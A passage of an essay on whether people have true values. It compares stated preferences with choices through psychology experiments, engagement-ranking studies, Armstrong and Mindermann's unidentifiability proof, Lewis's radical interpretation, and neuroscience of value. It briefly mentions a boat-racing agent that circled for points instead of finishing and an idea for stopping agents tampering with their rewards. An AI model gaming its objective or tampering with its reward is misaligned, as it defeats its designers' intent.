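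Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those who were late. There were only 40 students, and the last figure represents one student out of ten. Of the students whose talk was on the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but with so few students, the experiment can't rule out that thinking about the parable had a real effect.

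The study is weaker evidence about preference claims than it first appears. Darley and Batson had measured how the students were religious, but not whether they said they would help a stranger. Some of the hurried students seem not to have realized that the man might need help until they thought about it later, so by Hausman's argument, walking past him revealed no preference about helping people in need. Others arrived looking anxious, and Darley and Batson suggest that they were not callous but torn between the man and the experimenter, whom they had been helping and who was waiting for them.

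Experiments like this are as much a problem for choices as for claims. If being late can decide whether a student helps, whether that student helped today is a poor guide to whether they will help tomorrow. Turchin cites the psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett, who estimate that neither a person's traits nor their past behaviour correlates much above .3 with what they will do in a new situation. But this estimate applies to single acts. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May (1928) gave schoolchildren many tests of honesty, and any two tests correlated at only about .23. If each test is equally informative, the correlation between one set of *n* tests and another is *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation between single tests. For sets of ten, the correlation is .75. A child's average honesty can therefore be quite predictable even if their behaviour on any one occasion is not.

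Turchin's most famous example is the Stanford Prison Experiment. In August 1971, Philip Zimbardo's team randomly assigned 24 young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison, and stopped after six days because some of the guards had become cruel. The team concluded that the role of guard had been enough to make them cruel. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel (2019), in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, used archive recordings to argue that the experimenters had encouraged the cruelty. Before the prisoners arrived, Zimbardo told the guards that they could create boredom and fear, and referred to guards and experimenters together as "we". Some guards still refused to be harsh. In a later prison study by Reicher and Haslam, the guards got no such encouragement and showed no inclination to be cruel. The historian Thibault Le Texier similarly concluded that the Stanford guards had received coaching,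 as Perry (2025) describes in *Was the infamous Stanford Prison Experiment a big fat lie?*

In *Statement from Philip Zimbardo*, Zimbardo answered that none of the criticisms alters the main lesson, that roles and outside pressures can influence people more than they realise. Zimbardo, Haney and colleagues (2018) agreed with Haslam and Reicher in a joint letter, *Dealing with toxic behaviour*, that their two prison studies are best seen as "one-trial demonstration studies". The Stanford study is therefore a poor basis for any general claim about values. If the guards were partly following a leader whose project they believed in, their conduct may even have expressed something they valued, such as helping science.

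Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which Turchin also mentions, come closer to comparing words with deeds. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 men obeyed an experimenter's orders to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level. Milgram also described the procedure to 110 people who had not taken part and asked what they would do. All said they would stop before the end. Although none of them was tested, it is very unlikely that all 110 were right.

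### What users engage with and what they say they want

Social media companies have built the theory of revealed preference into their products. Their ranking algorithms predict which posts a user will reply to, share or linger on, and show more of those. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether this gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

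Twitter users rated the tweets chosen by the site's algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's political tweets were much angrier, and reading them made users angrier too. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so by that measure they preferred the algorithm.

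Sen's point that one act can have several motives is a likelier explanation for this result than Campbell's fences. In the Swiss study, claims and votes ranked applicants in roughly the same order but set different cutoffs, whereas here the two signals favour different political posts. A user may reply to a post because they enjoyed it or because it made them furious, and an algorithm that counts replies treats both as a request for more. Ziv Epstein and colleagues later followed 715 American users of the same site, now called X, and found that its feed tended to amplify posts that conflicted with the users' self-reported values. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed that angry replies had been causing people to see more of what angered them. Bier said the company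 had since given much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, and that this had reduced the problem.

Companies could rank posts by what people say they want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that does something like this by letting users set weights on the values in Schwartz's theory. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' own values and differed a lot from feeds ranked by engagement.

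Milli and colleagues found a drawback to stated preferences when they built a feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. The feed contained less anger and partisanship, mainly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents, but hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. This was an exploratory test with only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so users may have had few civil tweets from the other side to approve of. Still, it suggests that people favour their own side partly by choice, and not only from a reflex that algorithms exploit.

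### Grounds for trusting one signal over the other

People who trust choices over claims usually point out that choices have consequences. That is a good reason to prefer a real purchase to a hypothetical one, but it doesn't distinguish choices from claims in general. Telling one's family that one no longer believes in God can have far greater consequences than lingering on a post for a few seconds.

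Others trust claims because people have thought about them more. Milli and colleagues describe survey answers as more reflective than engagement, which seems fair for most scrolling. But a person who rates twenty tweets in a row is hardly thinking deeply, and someone who spends six months choosing a house has reflected far more than most survey respondents. These arguments seem to depend on what people give up or how much they reflect, and either can apply to a claim or a choice.

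One could instead look for a third measure and see which signal predicts it better. Mara's regrets, for example, match what she says, and a social media company could ask its users a month later whether they were glad of the time they had spent. This is worth doing, but it doesn't settle which signal is the true one unless we already think that regret or gladness reveals what people value. Regret depends on beliefs and circumstances as much as choices do. Mara may regret the meat only because a colleague saw her eating it.

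If claims and choices are both imperfect measures of the same thing, we would need to know how each goes wrong. We can't learn this from behaviour alone, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of values and errors, and removing the mistakes from a person's choices requires some standard for what counts as a mistake. Claims and choices might instead measure different things, as Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots suggest. In that case, someone planning the canteen's orders should look at Mara's choices, while someone cooking her a birthday dinner should probably ask her.

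People often pick one signal without any of this. Many of the men in Milgram's laboratory protested and said they wanted to stop even as they pressed the next switch. We tend to think their words showed what they really valued and the pressure of the situation explained the shocks, perhaps mainly because we approve of what they said. If a man had boasted that he would happily shock a stranger and then found that he couldn't, most of us would take his behavior as better evidence of his values than his boast.

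## Why the evidence does not single out one set of values

Anyone who calls Mara's four meat lunches lapses is making two guesses, one about what she wants and one about how well she acts on it. She may have wanted vegetarian food and failed to act on that on four days, or she may have wanted meat on those days and made no mistake. An observer sees only the lunches, which depend on both what she wants and how well she acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing a person's behavior, for however long, cannot separate the two. They also argued that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

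### Planner, reward and policy

A policy, in their terms, is a rule that assigns one action to every situation a person could be in. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 that represents how much she wants to take it. A planner turns these wants into actions by taking a reward function and returning a policy. Mara's intelligence, haste and weakness of will are all part of her planner. If *p* is the planner, *R* the reward function and π the policy, then *p*(*R*) = π. Any pair of *p* and *R* that produces Mara's actual policy is "compatible" with it.

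Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows Mara's whole policy, including what she would do in canteens she will never visit. The observer can therefore predict her perfectly, and the only remaining task is to separate what she wants from how she acts on it.

Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns Mara's actual policy whatever reward function it receives. This planner describes someone whose wants don't affect what she does. With it, Mara could want anything, including to go hungry, and still eat the same ten lunches.

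### Three readings of ten lunches

Some less extreme pairs also fit. Mara sometimes chose differently when the dishes were in the same order, so it is easiest to treat each day as a separate situation. The framework allows this because a situation can include everything that happened before it.

| Reading of Mara | Reward on the six vegetarian days | Reward on the four meat days | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
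| Vegetarian with lapses | Vegetarian 1, meat 0 | Vegetarian 1, meat 0 | Takes the higher-scoring dish, except on four days |
| Flawless pursuer | Vegetarian 1, meat 0 | Vegetarian 0, meat 1 | Always takes the higher-scoring dish |
| Perfect frustrator | Vegetarian −1, meat 0 | Vegetarian 0, meat −1 | Always takes the lower-scoring dish |

All three readings fit the same lunches, but each would lead someone trying to help her to act differently. A helper who accepted the first would bring her the vegetarian dish every day. One who accepted the second, that she wanted exactly what she took each day, would bring whatever she was going to take anyway. One who accepted the third, that she always wanted the other dish and never got it, would bring the dish she was not going to take. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that if we assume nothing about the planner,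 whatever a helper does could turn out to be at least half as bad as the worst thing it could have done.

A more familiar version of the problem arises even for people who make no mistakes, because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes this as a challenge shared by economics and machine learning. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling all of Mara's rewards would leave her preferences unchanged. Observing her in more settings, such as a canteen that serves meat grown without animals, can reduce the rest. But no new canteen would expose the perfect frustrator, who chooses wrongly in all of them.

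### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The pursuer and the frustrator look contrived, so one might hope to exclude them by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them.

Suppose someone finds the shortest program that predicts all of Mara's lunches. We can turn it into the flawless pursuer by adding two instructions: score 1 for whatever the program predicts and 0 for anything else, then take the dish with the highest score. This makes the program only slightly longer. No compatible pair can be much shorter than the original program, because applying the pair's planner to its reward function also predicts the lunches. So the pursuer is always nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair, and so is the frustrator.

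Every sensible pair of planner and rewards also has a mirror image, in which each reward has the opposite sign and the planner aims for low scores. The mirror image of the vegetarian with lapses is a devoted meat-eater who takes the wrong dish on six days out of ten. The rules "take the higher-scoring dish" and "take the lower-scoring dish" are equally long, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer the vegetarian explanation.

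These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which a single character stands for the vegetarian with lapses. Armstrong and Mindermann's results require only a language in which instructions such as "reverse the sign" are short, which seems a fair condition.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, on informal grounds, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the contrived ones. A sensible pair has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was. For the experiment with social security numbers, it would have to specify how far the digits distorted each student's prices and why the distortion seemed stronger for chocolates than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different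 ways, and another in which hearing an argument changed people's minds about which choice between gambles was rational. If such judgements vary while the behaviour stays the same, they must contain information that the behaviour doesn't.

A critic replied that a pair can be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If something like a vegetarian with lapses is producing Mara's lunches, the shortest program that predicts them may contain that pair, and a program containing the flawless pursuer would be a little longer. The critic added that, by the same reasoning, physicists could not find the laws of nature, because one can also divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in contrived ways. Armstrong answered that physicists are like someone trying to predict Mara's lunches, and that dividing the lunches into wants and errors is an extra step.

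The critic is right that the conjecture remains unproved, and this could matter. If each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability, a pursuer explanation ten bits longer than the vegetarian one would be about a thousand times less likely. But the devoted meat-eater explanation is as short as the vegetarian one, so something other than simplicity has to rule it out.

### Claims are behaviour too

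Asking Mara what she prefers does not rule out any of the readings. She says that she prefers vegetarian lunches and regrets taking the meat, but a policy covers everything a person does, including talking and looking sorry. On the flawless pursuer reading, Mara wants to take the meat on Tuesday, say "I prefer vegetarian lunches" when a colleague asks, and express regret afterwards. On the frustrator reading, she wants to say something else and fails.

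Her claims do help if we assume that people who answer calmly usually say what they want. If we add that regret usually marks a mistake, the vegetarian with lapses is clearly the best of the three. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these "normative" because they concern what it is reasonable to want and to do, and no observation implies them. They compare this to David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. We also need an assumption to infer her values from her choices. If we assume that people take what they want when they are free to choose, the flawless pursuer is the best of the three.

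People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some of the assumptions behind these judgments. But they don't think we can simply adopt each person's view of herself, because changing the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Anyone who relies on people's claims about their values therefore has to say which claims to trust.

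Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) write in *Supervised Reward Inference* that later work showed an incorrect model of how people act almost always leads to incorrect reward functions, and that in some settings a tiny error in the model can cause an enormous one in the rewards. They train a system on examples of behaviour for which the rewards are already known, so they don't have to model how people act. This works well for robot tasks, where researchers can set the goal themselves, but there is no record of Mara's true values to train on, and the closest substitute is what she says.

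Turchin's position avoids the problem if it treats claims only as something to record and describe, because it then doesn't have to sort anything into wants and errors. But then Mara's claim can't show that her meat lunches were mistakes. Calling them lapses because of what she said assumes that her words are a better guide to what she wants than what she ate.

### Lewis's principles of charity

The philosopher David Lewis had approached the same problem by asking which assumptions are already part of the idea of wanting something. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about what he believes, desires or means. He asks "how do the facts determine these facts?", rather than how we could discover them in practice, and answers that they do so through principles people already use to understand each other.

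Under the Rationalization Principle, we attribute to Karl beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. Applied to Mara, the principle excludes the perfect frustrator and the devoted meat-eater, but the flawless pursuer satisfies it even better than the vegetarian with lapses does. Under the Principle of Charity, we attribute desires that we might have had in her place, given her evidence and upbringing. Few of us would have a basic desire for meat on exactly those four days. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* collects similar examples from Lewis's later work. Lewis holds that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible, and that we shouldn't interpret anyone as wanting a long life only on the condition that they weren't born on a Monday. Elliott also stresses that Lewis expected people to be only roughly rational, which leaves room for Mara's lapses.

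The method Lewis favoured starts by treating what Karl says as more behaviour to interpret, with no special authority. A later principle holds that Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. Lewis thought there should be a matching principle for desires, which is the one a defender of preference claims most needs, but he didn't see how to state it.

Like Armstrong and Mindermann, Lewis held that behaviour doesn't determine a person's values without further principles, but he thought the principles largely define what desires are. If he was right, someone who says that Mara wants the opposite of everything she pursues is misusing the word "want". In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he added that the best overall scheme for interpreting people is correct by definition, and that it should fit human beings in general, not Karl alone. He compared Karl to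 a faulty pocket calculator. A physical state that counts as storing a number in normal calculators of that model also counts as storing it in the faulty one, even if the fault stops the number from having its usual effects. Similarly, Mara could want to avoid meat even if that want seldom affected her choices.

This is a good answer to the perfect frustrator, but it works less well for readings that are closer together. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that interpreters with different desires will reach different charitable interpretations. A vegetarian might see Mara as a vegetarian with lapses, while a cattle farmer might see a woman who likes meat and whose colleagues make her feel guilty about it.

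Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also argue that the decision theory Lewis relied on leaves too much open. Suppose Karla (their version of Karl) considers having a successful career and snow falling in London, and having a successful career and snow falling in Copenhagen. Even if we knew every choice she was disposed to make, we might not be able to use the theory to work out which combination she thought more likely. They argue that theories that settle more either require more consistency than ordinary people have or need information that the interpreter couldn't get from physical facts. Elliott thinks critics often misunderstand the role of such theories in Lewis's account, and Lewis had other principles. But Lewis only sketched them, so it is hard to tell how much they would settle.

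Lewis accepted that no interpretation may fit the confused desires of a compulsive thief perfectly, and that several may fit about equally well. Where the best interpretations conflict, he held that the person's attitudes are indeterminate. But he refused to accept that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. He called this a credo, and wrote that anyone who proved otherwise would have proved only that some principle was still missing.

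Lewis also started from all the physical facts, including those inside the head, whereas Donald Davidson started from behaviour, as *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this kind of evidence in an example about poker. Alice has a very strong hand and calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think he has the better cards because he seems confident. These opposite desires lead to the same move.

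If Alice were a computer program, we could read it and see which calculation it performs. But we would learn what she wants only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning actually represents that chance. A brain has no labels, so evidence from inside the head also needs interpreting, though it could still rule out many interpretations that fit her behaviour.

### Whether there is anything to find

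Charlie Steiner, who argued that people have many natural abstractions called "human values", draws the stronger conclusion that people have no single set of true values. To extract values from a person, someone must decide which physical system counts as the person, which circumstances to observe her in, how to infer what she wants from what she does, what to do when she contradicts herself, and how to extend the result to new situations. Steiner thinks that no way of making these decisions is privileged and that different ways can give very different results.

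One of Steiner's examples is driving. If Steiner really wants to survive, driving is a mistake caused by a poor feel for statistics, but if the driving is sensible, Steiner's goal must be something more complicated than survival. This is a better example than the perfect frustrator because a reasonable person could accept either reading.

*Goodhart*, Steiner's summary of the argument, concedes that assuming people have "some True Values" works well in most everyday cases. In one well-known example, a program trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game went round in circles and never finished the course, which was plainly not what its designers wanted.

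A commenter objected that Steiner's list shows only that values are hard to infer. No model of wants and beliefs will predict a person perfectly, but that is true of most models and not very interesting. To establish that there are no true values in a more interesting sense, Steiner would have to show that no such model comes close, and none of the difficulties on the list shows this. Steiner replied that the main target was the naive picture in which each person has a utility function against which one can check a machine's conduct, and agreed that the claim needed to be clearer. The objection seems right, because a person can have one true set of values even if the evidence fits several.

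Another commenter argued that Armstrong and Mindermann's result ignores what we know about people apart from their behaviour. Natural selection produced us, for example, which tells us a lot about what we probably want. Steiner answered that this helps only if we already know what evolved creatures tend to want, and that we learned this by interpreting other creatures. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't make the evidence worthless, because an assumption that makes sense of millions of creatures has more support than one chosen to fit Mara. The commenter also argued that if there is no fact about what people want overall, there is no fact about whether a machine is aligned with them, and so no alignment problem. That would be an awkward consequence, but it isn't evidence that the fact exists. (Steiner has proposed a way to describe such failures without true values.)

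Someone who believes that Mara has true values has to say which assumptions pick out one reading of her, and why those assumptions are correct. Choosing them because they give the expected answer would be circular. Lewis's view that they are part of what "wanting" means is a promising start, but its defenders also need to show that these assumptions leave only minor disagreements, and so far they mostly just hope this is true.

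To deny that the woman has true values, someone needs two interpretations of what she wants that fit everything about her, including her brain and her history. Both must use "want" in an ordinary sense, and they must disagree about something important. The best candidates are probably that she is a vegetarian who sometimes gives in, and that she wants meat on some days but also wants to be the kind of person who doesn't eat it. Her lunches, her claim and her regrets fit both interpretations, but nobody knows whether the other facts about her would.

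The answer may also differ from one value to another. Lewis suggested that where the best interpretations of a person conflict, we could attribute to that person only what the interpretations have in common. Both readings of Mara imply that she would rather not be someone who eats meat at lunch. They differ on whether she wanted the meat on Tuesday, and there may be no fact that settles it.

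## True values as a hidden source in the mind

Mara feels disappointment, relief and longing, which give her evidence about her values that an observer of her behaviour lacks. If she eats lentils for a week, finds them dull and concludes that she never really wanted them, she is treating her wants as something she can be wrong about. One account of true values takes this literally. On this account, her values are a structure inside her mind, her beliefs about them are guesses, and her preference claims report those guesses.

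### Learning what one values

John Wentworth and David Lorell defend this account on LessWrong. They begin by noting that people often say they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that they pursued a goal for years before deciding they had only been following a social script. These people mean that they were wrong about their own values, rather than that their urges have changed. Wentworth and Lorell infer that people have something like a map of their values and correct it as evidence comes in.

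Wentworth and Lorell think people learn about their values the way a guitarist learns about the strings, by forming beliefs that they can check. Many things adapt without forming beliefs. The skin on the guitarist's fingertips, for example, adapts to the strings without representing them.

It is hard to see what could count as evidence about values, since facts about the world don't seem to determine what anyone should want. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the brain treats its reward signals as evidence about values, and combines them with everything else the person believes. Reward signals make some experiences feel good or bad and reinforce whatever led to them. They clearly affect what people value, but a burst of pleasure is not itself a value. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a follow-up post, notes that Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt had proposed an idealised version of this idea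 for artificial agents, mainly to stop them from tampering with their own rewards.

Wentworth and Lorell's example is a first meal of escamoles, a dish served in Mexico City. The eater enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. After learning that they are ant larvae, the eater pictures them squirming, feels disgusted and thinks less of the dish. The eater then hears that escamoles are very healthy and thinks better of them again, without feeling anything new, because of an existing belief that health is valuable. Finally, the eater reasons that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths, so the disgust is poor evidence about what the eater values, and partly returns to the first opinion.

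Statisticians call the last step "explaining away". Suppose the eater initially sees a 20% chance that they really object to eating larvae and a 50% chance that they have an automatic aversion to insects. Suppose also that either would cause disgust and nothing else would. Feeling disgusted raises the probability of a real objection from 20% to 33%. If the eater then becomes certain of the automatic aversion, that probability falls back to 20%, because the aversion would have caused the disgust anyway.

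This is a good description of how people reason about their reactions, but it depends on knowing which reactions to discount. The eater's pleasure in rich food is probably as automatic as the disgust, yet the eater counts the pleasure as evidence of a value. The everyday remarks are also weaker evidence than they seem. Bem and McConnell's students changed their opinions and then reported having held the new ones all along. Someone who has stopped wanting something could similarly come to believe they never wanted it.

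One commenter objected that talk of learning about values implies that people's desires gradually converge on some fact, and doubted that they do. Another asked where the values come from. The answer was that people value many different things, that some of their estimates of value may represent something real while others don't, and that nobody yet understands what determines whether they do. This answer is candid, but it leaves the account's central claim unexplained.

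One psychological theory uses a similar kind of inference but doesn't assume that true values are hidden in the mind. *The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) proposes that people have built-in "basic values", such as food, freedom from pain and the esteem of others. The brain considers several possible ultimate values and infers which would bring the most reward across all the situations a person expects to face. In Rigoli's example, Alexander the Great gives conquest a probability of 0.7, philosophy 0.1 and luxury 0.2. He adopts conquest and pursues it everywhere, even at the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding than rousing the nobles to war.

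In Rigoli's example, Alexander works out which ultimate value would serve him best. Once he adopts conquest, he pursues it for its own sake. He could be wrong about how rewarding conquest will be, but he had no love of conquest to discover before he chose it. Evidence that people use reward to decide what they value would therefore support both Rigoli's theory and Wentworth and Lorell's.

### Whether reward signals fit one set of values

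If people have beliefs about their values, there should be something that those beliefs are about. Wentworth and Lorell compare it to a fictional object. In their example, a television shows a strange object, a "squirgle", that a computer program has generated. There is no squirgle anywhere else, but because the images are consistent, viewers can recognise it from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch they had missed. Someone who refused to think in terms of a squirgle would find the images much harder to predict or summarise.

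On this view, the reward signals in a person's brain are like the images. The person's actual values exist to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly summarises many of those signals. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is an empirical claim and could be false. If a person's reward signals don't compress well, the sceptic about that person's true values is right.

This is close to Dennett's test for real patterns, applied to rewards instead of beliefs or choices. The account specifies what would refute it, which counts in its favor. But applying the test would require a long record of someone's reward signals, which nobody has. The most convincing result would be a valuation that fits most of the record and predicts which of the person's confident claims they will later take back.

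The test can also distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. If a new parent's rewards differ consistently from those before the birth, the parent's values have changed. Someone who expected to enjoy power, and then feels squeamish about trampling on others to get it, may realise that they would always have felt that way. In that case only their beliefs have changed. A commenter brought up rats that dislike very salty water until they are short of salt, and then like it. The commenter thought it more insightful to say that the rats always value a healthy balance in the body. The reply was that this is correct if a single valuation summarises the rats' rewards better than two do.

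Another reply is that even a complete record might leave some doubt about a person's values. The comparison is to the temperature of a gas. Someone who knew the speed of every particle could estimate the temperature very closely but not exactly, because slightly different temperatures could have produced the same speeds.

Drugs are a harder case. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush as a fault in the signal, as if half the television screen had turned blue. A commenter pointed out that some users say they love and value the drug. According to the commenter, people regard a craving as their own if they like the idea of themselves giving in to it, and as an intrusion if they don't. Someone whose allergy pill makes them tired may resent the tiredness at first and then decide that they want to sleep.

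Compression doesn't settle this disagreement. "The drug causes a rush" is a short rule that predicts many reward signals, so any good summary would include it. Calling the rush a value instead of a fault would not make the summary longer. Armstrong made a similar point about Mara's lunches, that predicting them is a different task from dividing them into wants and errors.

A further objection concerns a person who loses all reward signals but has a device for programming new ones. This person would presumably choose settings to suit what they already believed they valued, so their values would seem to lie somewhere other than in the signals. The reply compared these beliefs to a temporary copy of a database, which can be used to restore the database after an accident, although the database is normally the authoritative version. That may be how brains normally work, but even on this account,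 people can keep much of what matters to them in their beliefs about their values, and these beliefs are closer to preference claims than reward signals are.

### Yearning and what people call good

In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (November 2025), Wentworth suggested a simpler way for people to find their values, which is to imagine various things and notice which ones make them feel yearning. His own list includes a great night of dancing and a mathematical theory of how minds work inside. He uses "goodness" to mean the messages people spread about what others should value, such as that one shouldn't steal or pick one's nose. Values and goodness overlap, especially when it comes to love, but they can conflict. For example, when and where people condemned desire between men, gay men mostly still felt it, and many also felt ashamed or hid it.

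Wentworth doesn't recommend ignoring goodness, since people who ignore it may end up poor, in prison or without anyone who trusts them. But if the distinction between goodness and values is right, many claims about preferences describe goodness instead. Mara may have learned that considerate people prefer vegetarian lunches, and so say she does too.

The line between true values and values picked up from others is not very clear. A commenter described a twelve-year-old girl who loves a style of dress because older teenagers wear it. She got the taste from other people, but it is as heartfelt as her taste in how to arrange her pillows. Wentworth replied that the style is among her true values if the style itself stirs the feeling, but not if she is mainly anxious to be liked. This is reasonable, though she may find it hard to tell which is the case.

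Another commenter firmly believes people should help sick friends, but feels no yearning at the thought of buying groceries and driving them over, and mostly finds it annoying. This is a serious problem for the proposal. Yearning may be a fair measure of desire, but values in Schwartz's sense are standards for judging actions, and people often meet their standards without longing to.

A third commenter asked about a sadist who loves torturing animals and has learned from others that it is wrong. On Wentworth's account, torture seems to be one of the sadist's values. Wentworth replied that the sadist might have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping friends, but accepted that if nearly everyone enjoyed torturing animals, they should do it by their own values. Yet in an earlier discussion of a sadist who disapproves of hurting people, the suggestion was that he could explain the pleasure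 away as a hard-wired response. The account allows both answers because it has no rule for when to explain a pleasure away.

### Values as concepts learned from other people

The researcher Beren Millidge proposes nearly the reverse of Wentworth's picture, while stressing that the proposal is speculative. In this hypothesis, human values are mainly linguistic concepts. Children hear people talk about fairness, loyalty and kindness, and the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns these concepts by predicting sights and sounds, much as a language model learns from text. The brain's reward system then attaches good or bad feelings to them. Once people have enough food and shelter, strong physical rewards become rarer, and people increasingly plan by asking what someone in their position *should* do, taking most of the answer from their culture.

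The hypothesis explains why people's values contradict each other (nothing forces the concepts to fit together) and how a conversation can change someone's values (by changing how the concepts relate). Good feelings also spread between concepts that often occur together. If Mara admires one policy and keeps hearing about it alongside another, she may come to like the second, even if the two have no logical connection. Millidge thinks this is why people's opinions on unrelated political questions tend to correlate.

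If values are linguistic concepts, preference claims are close to their source. When Mara says she values kindness, she would be using the same concept that guides her when she acts on that value. Her claim could still differ from her conduct, since Millidge thinks that habits of thought can outlast the values that formed them and that physical rewards often override values.

A commenter objected that nothing privileges words over other concepts. People can value one sense of a word but not another, some struggle to put their values into words, and inner speech plays a larger part in some people's thinking than in others'. Millidge agreed that literal words aren't privileged. He meant "linguistic" to refer to abstract representations in the cortex that language has helped shape and can mostly express. This makes the hypothesis more plausible but adds a step between the source and Mara's claims,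 because she has to translate her concept into words and may do it badly.

Another critic thought that older drives, such as the desire for status, remain strong, and that the values people can put into words may largely be the ones that spread well from person to person. Millidge answered that people do seek status, but by living up to whatever those around them value. Both could be right, since they differ over whether to call the drive or the concept the person's value, which a brain scan could not settle.

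People who lose their language after a stroke could help test how much values depend on words. If they stop caring about fairness, or apply it inconsistently, that would support the literal version of the hypothesis. If they object to the same injustices as before, their values must depend on concepts that survive without words.

### Value signals in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for values more directly, often by recording from single neurons in monkeys. Much of this work concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons there that respond to a smell associated with a juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The smell hasn't changed, so the neurons seem to track what the juice is worth to the animal at the time. According to *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*,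 some neurons in the area encode the value of each offer and others encode the value of the chosen one, in the same way whatever the alternatives are.

These signals may also affect choices. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) reports that a weak electrical current in this area raised the value monkeys placed on individual offers and biased their choices predictably, while a stronger current made their choices more erratic. In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) found, for each of two monkeys, the mixture of the best and worst gambles that it liked as much as a middle one. Neurons in the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, responded equally to options that the monkey liked equally, even when it had no choice to make.

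Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally computes values. They use "value" to mean a number on a single scale that covers food, money and free time. People can often choose without one. Someone offered an orange or a car can take the orange if thirsty and the car if stranded, without assigning a value to either. Someone looking for a flat can compare the rents and, if one is clearly lower, choose that flat without comparing anything else.

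An animal can also learn what to do without learning what anything is worth. Suppose four actions bring one, two, three and three drops of juice. A learner that adjusts only its tendencies to act may end up always taking the third action, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It gets as much juice as possible, but its tendencies don't show that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

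Hayden and Niv describe an experiment in which people seem to have learned in this way. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. When they then had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to choose the punishing one, which was worth less but had been the right choice in its own pair.

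Hayden and Niv think recordings of neurons are weaker evidence than they seem, because anything that influences choice, including attention and the vigour of a movement, will be correlated with value. In one early study, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse, which looks more like a comparison than a value. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that some studies found steadier responses, but think most did not.

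Hayden and Niv propose two tests. If neurons encode value, their response to two cues that each signal 0.1 millilitres of juice should match their response to a single cue that signals 0.2. And if researchers change an animal's preference without changing what the juice is worth, for example by showing it one option more often, the response should stay the same. Passing both tests would support the view that the neurons encode value. Hayden and Niv report that, so far, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex does change when preferences change in this way, which counts against that view.

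More recent results are mixed. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, tracked monkeys' eyes and found that neurons encoded the value of whichever feature the monkey was attending to, independently of the option's other features. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that switching off part of the orbitofrontal cortex did not change rats' choices, and earlier work had found the same for another part. But Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed activity in part of the area to make such choices. A 2026 review, *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, lists as one of the unresolved controversies whether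 choices always require a single combined value.

The stimulation experiment is good evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex influences monkeys' choices, but a current might also bias choices by drawing attention to one offer. Even an undisputed value signal for juice would be very different from Mara's true values. A similar signal in her brain would measure how much she wants the lentils at the counter today, but not whether avoiding meat matters more to her than eating whatever her friends have cooked.

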